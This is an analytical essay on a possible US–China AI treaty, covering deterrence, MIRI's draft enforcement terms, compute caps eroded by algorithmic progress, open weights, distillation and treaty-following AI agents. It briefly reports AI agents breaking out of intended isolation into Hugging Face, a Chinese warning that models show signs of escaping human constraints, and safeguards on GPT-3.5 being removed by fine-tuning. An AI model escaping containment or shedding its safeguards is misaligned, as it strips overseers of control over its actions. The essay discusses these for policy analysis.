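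There are signs that this concern is more than diplomacy. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

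The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such rules would give the state more of the control over its developers that it would need to carry out a treaty.

The essay suggests that some influential people in China fear the technology itself, which matters for the payoff analysis. But it does not commit the government to anything, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in limits on the country ahead of it. China would reveal more about its intentions if it agreed to cap its own training or let foreign inspectors into its data centres, but the September texts contain neither commitment.

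China also wants to move faster. Lee expects China to promote AI agents while writing rules for them, because it sees the agents as a chance to leap ahead. A country that still hopes to overtake its rival has less reason to accept a freeze.

Some in China suspect that safety talks are a way to hold the country back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to Thorbecke. The American chip controls make this fear reasonable. On 6 November, Vice Premier He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" to Bessent about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Ten days later, the United States tightened its chip rules. Many Chinese officials would see an American proposal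 to cap training compute as an extension of the same policy unless it clearly restricted American companies too.

### Whether arms control requires equals

One common objection to a treaty is that arms control works only between equals, because the leading country sees no reason to stop and the country behind refuses to make its weakness permanent.

Early nuclear diplomacy supports this. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to hand its weapons to an international authority once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. China has long refused to accept such limits because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

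But unequal countries have made agreements too. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain could keep under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other parties.

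The claim is therefore too strong, though lasting inequality does make an agreement fragile. Japan came to resent its ratio, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the treaty's limits from the end of 1936. This history better fits the narrower claim in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) that China will not accept a deal that puts it *permanently* in second place.

An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race to a powerful military technology is. If both countries get the technology at about the same time, the balance of power survives. This is a good argument against trying to win narrowly. But a close race also makes cheating more dangerous. If the United States led by six months and China secretly gained three, the United States would still be ahead. If they were level, the same violation would put China in front, so inspectors would have to detect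 it sooner.

A freeze on training would leave American companies with the better models. To compensate China, negotiators could give it access to those models, relax chip controls as inspections began, or let Chinese developers continue until they reached an agreed level, at which both countries would stop. China would prefer the last option, but it would require the United States to give up the lead that Bessent calls its best defence.

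Salib would also have the United States threaten to restrict trade to bring China into a mutual deal. The threat might work if China believed accepting limits would end it. Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, thinks both governments have already overused this tactic. China can restrict rare earths and other minerals in return, and he argues that each new control invites retaliation without giving either side lasting leverage. Trade threats would also confirm the Chinese suspicion that safety is a pretext for containment. They would be more credible if Washington first announced what limits it would accept on its own companies.

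## How breaches would be answered and rules kept current

Even if the United States and China accepted limits, either might break them in secret, so the treaty would have to ensure that cheating was not worth the risk. The technology would also keep changing, so a limit that worked at signing might be largely ineffective a few years later.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a government if the chance of detection, multiplied by the size of the penalty, is greater than the gain from cheating:

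chance of detection × penalty > gain

If a violation would bring a gain of 10 and the penalty is 25, the chance of detection must exceed 40% (10 ÷ 25) to deter it. If inspectors found only 30% of hidden data centres, the penalty would have to exceed about 33.

The formula assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even when caught. If inspectors could stop a training run before it finished, the cheat would lose the gain too, and a 29% chance of detection would be enough (10 ÷ 35). The formula also assumes that punishment always follows detection. If inspectors caught 80% of violations but governments agreed on a penalty in only half of those cases, a cheat would face a 40% chance of punishment and break even. Iran's case shows how a detected violation can go unpunished, since Russia and China can veto any penalty in the Security Council.

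A decisive military or economic advantage could make deterrence fail. If the gain were 1,000, a penalty of 25 would deter nobody, even if detection were certain. A government with superintelligence might also escape the penalty by disabling its rivals' weapons or growing so rich that an embargo hardly mattered. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory because they think everyone loses a race to superintelligence. But deterrence depends on what the cheating government believes, and one that shared their fear would have little reason to cheat. If a government didn't share it, other countries would have to stop its project before it succeeded.

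### From inquiry to force

MIRI's draft provides for increasingly severe responses.

| Response | Who decides | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Any member | The accused acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains within five days |
| Challenge inspection | The council, by consensus | The accused gives access within 24 hours; at most 20 inspections per country a year |
| Penalties for a violation | The council | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, a call for sanctions |
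| "Protective Actions" | Any member with credible evidence | Sabotage, seizure of chips or military attack, as a last resort |

The deadlines are short by the standards of arms control; the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows ten days for an explanation. But in five days, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 17 times the draft's ceiling. The same chips would need almost five months to match the largest known training run, so the low ceiling gives other governments some time to respond.

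The voting rule is a bigger weakness. The United States and China, the council's only initial members, could each block a challenge inspection of their own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have let a majority of 15 countries order one. The current draft instead lets each of the two run its own verification, with full access to the technical body's information. A member can also take a Protective Action without a prior vote, because the council reviews the action afterwards. In practice, each great power would have to rely on its own spies and armed forces to hold the other to the agreement.

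The draft sets conditions for using force. Except in an emergency, a member must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians, say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and take no territory. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. A country outside the treaty has made no such promise and could treat the attack as an act of war.

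The main objection to the whole article is that a strike on a data centre could start a war, and between nuclear powers such a war could kill more people than most AI accidents. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against dangerous programmes regardless of treaties, and that clear conditions strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to carry out the threat, but expects them to follow through if they were worried enough to restrain their own developers.

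Barnett's reply is plausible for a small country's secret project but much less convincing for China or the United States, because governments that fear superintelligence would still fear nuclear war. The draft's precedents are also mixed. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010 without starting a war. The air strikes of June 2025 did far more damage, but inspectors have not seen Iran's highly enriched uranium since. Bombing a data centre could similarly destroy the chips while copies of the model survived elsewhere.

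### Leaving the agreement

The draft has no end date. A member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, a condition also found in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with the Convention's 90 days. During that year it must give up or disable all its registered groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other countries may still use force against it if it works towards superintelligence.

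Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They wrote the terms with North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind. The terms might work for a country with a few data centres. But the United States has most of the world's AI chips, and it is hard to imagine a president dismantling them to comply with an agreement's exit terms. A great power that wanted to leave would more likely stop cooperating and dare the others to respond.

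The drafters therefore suggest some stronger options. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's data centres. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

Chips that need renewed approval have an advantage over sanctions, because other countries can respond to a breach by withholding approval, without having to organise a punishment. However, a government might also withhold approval during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, and hackers would have a strong reason to attack the system. Data centres in third countries would give smaller countries more influence than most of the chokepoints they now hold, but the owners would have to trust the host countries.

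### How a fixed cap loosens

A treaty that sets a fixed cap on training compute can fail even if everyone obeys it, because better algorithms and data allow more capable models under the cap every year. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it halves six times in four years. A legal training run at the end of that period would be as effective as one 64 times larger at the start (2⁶ = 64).

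The eight-month figure is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. They studied 231 language models and found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a margin of error from 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Ho's latest best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is much faster, with the compute needed falling to a tenth each year. This includes post-training, which the older estimates mostly miss.

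| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Effective growth of a legal run in four years |
|---|---|---|
| To a half (low end of Ho's range) | 12 months | 16 times |
| To about a third | 8 months | 64 times |
| To a tenth (Ho's best guess) | 3.6 months | 10,000 times |
| To a fiftieth (high end of Ho's range) | 2.1 months | 6.25 million times |

By Ho's best guess, a training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would after four years be as effective as a run of 10^28 FLOP at the start, which is 20 times the largest known run. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months instead, the run at the ceiling would be equivalent to only about an eighth of the largest known run.

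These estimates are very uncertain, and Ho suggests that his own could change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of ability, and gets its high figure by weighting the levels subjectively.

A cap on training compute might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain may come from using more compute, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If runs could not grow, developers would miss some of these gains. But Ho notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far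 below any proposed cap. He also thinks much of the progress comes from better data, which a limit on compute does not restrict.

### Open weights and distillation

Limits on companies also lose much of their force once anyone can download an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag could be longer.

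The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI found an average of four months across all abilities since January 2026, but its *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking. An older model can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

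One disputed reason for the short lag is *distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Moonshot had said that its earlier K3 model progressed mainly through original design, not copying. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation.

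This is some evidence against the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. But the defences may not have stopped all of it, and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the public evidence better, though outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

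Distillation would weaken a compute cap regardless of who is right about Moonshot. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. MIRI's draft lets companies keep running models trained with far more compute than the cap allows, and a developer could use those models' answers to train a much smaller one. The draft's list of approved techniques could exclude distillation for medium-sized runs, but the smallest runs need no approval. A treaty could count the teacher's compute towards the student's total, but inspectors would then have to establish where the training data came from.

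### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Several laboratories can make some dangerous discoveries independently, without copying each other. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and newer "post-quantum" standards do not have them.

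OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government, which called for a faster move to the new standards. The companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*) and have restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). According to Digg, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to pause the research, but their statement announced no pause.

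Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, responded that week with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument, although both are American and have similar technology. If the United States alone stopped looking for weaknesses, it would lose time to repair its systems while others kept searching.

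Her argument is weaker against a treaty that limits frontier models everywhere. These discoveries came from models more advanced than any on sale, and a worldwide cap might have delayed them for years. It would also have delayed the warning to defenders, and a mathematician might still have found the weaknesses without AI. A treaty would therefore need rules for disclosing such discoveries as well as for preventing them. Telling every member at once could amount to publishing them, but telling only the great powers would leave everyone else exposed. The body could start by telling members which systems to replace, without explaining how to break them.

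### Changing the limits

If a cap becomes too loose, one remedy is to lower it. MIRI's draft lets its technical body change the thresholds unless the council objects. The body may also test models trained within the limits to check whether those limits are still safe. Under the earlier version, the head of the agency could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it by majority vote.

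Speed matters because AI progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

But lowering the cap can work for only a few years. Ho's best guess is that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^20 in four years to have the same effect. A single H100 could do that much training in about three days. Even if the cap had to halve only every eight months, it would fall to about 1.6 × 10^22 over those four years, which 16 unregistered H100s could reach in four weeks. A longer halt would also need the draft's restrictions on research.

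Review conferences are too slow to keep a training cap current. The draft schedules one every three years, and at Ho's best guess, effective training under a fixed cap would grow a thousandfold in that time. Conferences for the nuclear and biological treaties take place every five years. Parties to the nuclear treaty have never amended it, and parties to the biological treaty have mostly used reviews to add non-binding measures. Conferences are better suited to slower-moving questions, such as how to share benefits or when to end a halt.

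Rules that are easy to tighten may also be easy to relax. The current draft requires the council's consensus for amendments, which Scher and colleagues see as protection against short-term pressure. The earlier version gave every party a veto over amendments, so one country could have blocked any change, whether necessary or reckless.

### Limits on publishing weights

A treaty could also prohibit developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. Barnett classifies such a release as almost impossible to reverse.

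Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open models may move the danger instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing centres, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. Many other countries depend on open models to run and adapt AI themselves. If those models were unavailable, Gomes expects people would turn to foreign providers or unsupervised, unofficial channels. He adds that closed models are vulnerable too, since researchers removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. He would rather put controls in the chips, so that weights could be shared widely while the hardware checked how people used them.

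Gomes's point about dependence is strong, especially after the United States cut off foreign users in June. His argument about safety is less convincing. Much of his evidence concerns smuggled chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots, which shows that people evade restrictions but not that the restrictions increase the overall danger. A company can stop customers from retraining its closed model, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Secure chips would not help with the millions of older chips already in use, as he acknowledges.

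A narrow rule would answer some of his concerns. Developers could publish most models after testing, and withhold only those that gave substantial help with, say, biological weapons. Countries without enough computing power could use the withheld models through supervised data centres. China would have to take part in any such rule, because its companies publish the best open models. If only American open models were available, the lag would grow from roughly three months to six, by Raschka's measure. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries start by agreeing on standards for open models that might help with weapons of mass destruction.

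### AI agents that obey treaties

AI agents might help to enforce an agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents that carry out instructions except where this would breach a particular treaty. If an official asked an agent to start a training run on unregistered chips, for example, the agent would check the request against the treaty's text and refuse. Other countries would then have less need to monitor every instruction the government gave, and such monitoring could expose the government's secrets.

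AI agents that refuse to do banned research would become more useful as agents do more of the work. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research. Such agents would address that problem directly and could also prevent accidental breaches by officials who did not know the rules.

Treaties are often vague, so an AI agent built to follow one would have to decide what each clause required. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests using the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or creating special rules and tribunals. It covers only agents that states deploy, but private companies do most frontier research. Developers also cannot yet guarantee that an agent will obey any rule. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

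A government that wanted to cheat could retrain the agent or use a different one. Other countries would therefore need proof of which model was running in each data centre and proof that nobody had altered it. Checking this would still be less work than reading everything a government asked its agents to do.
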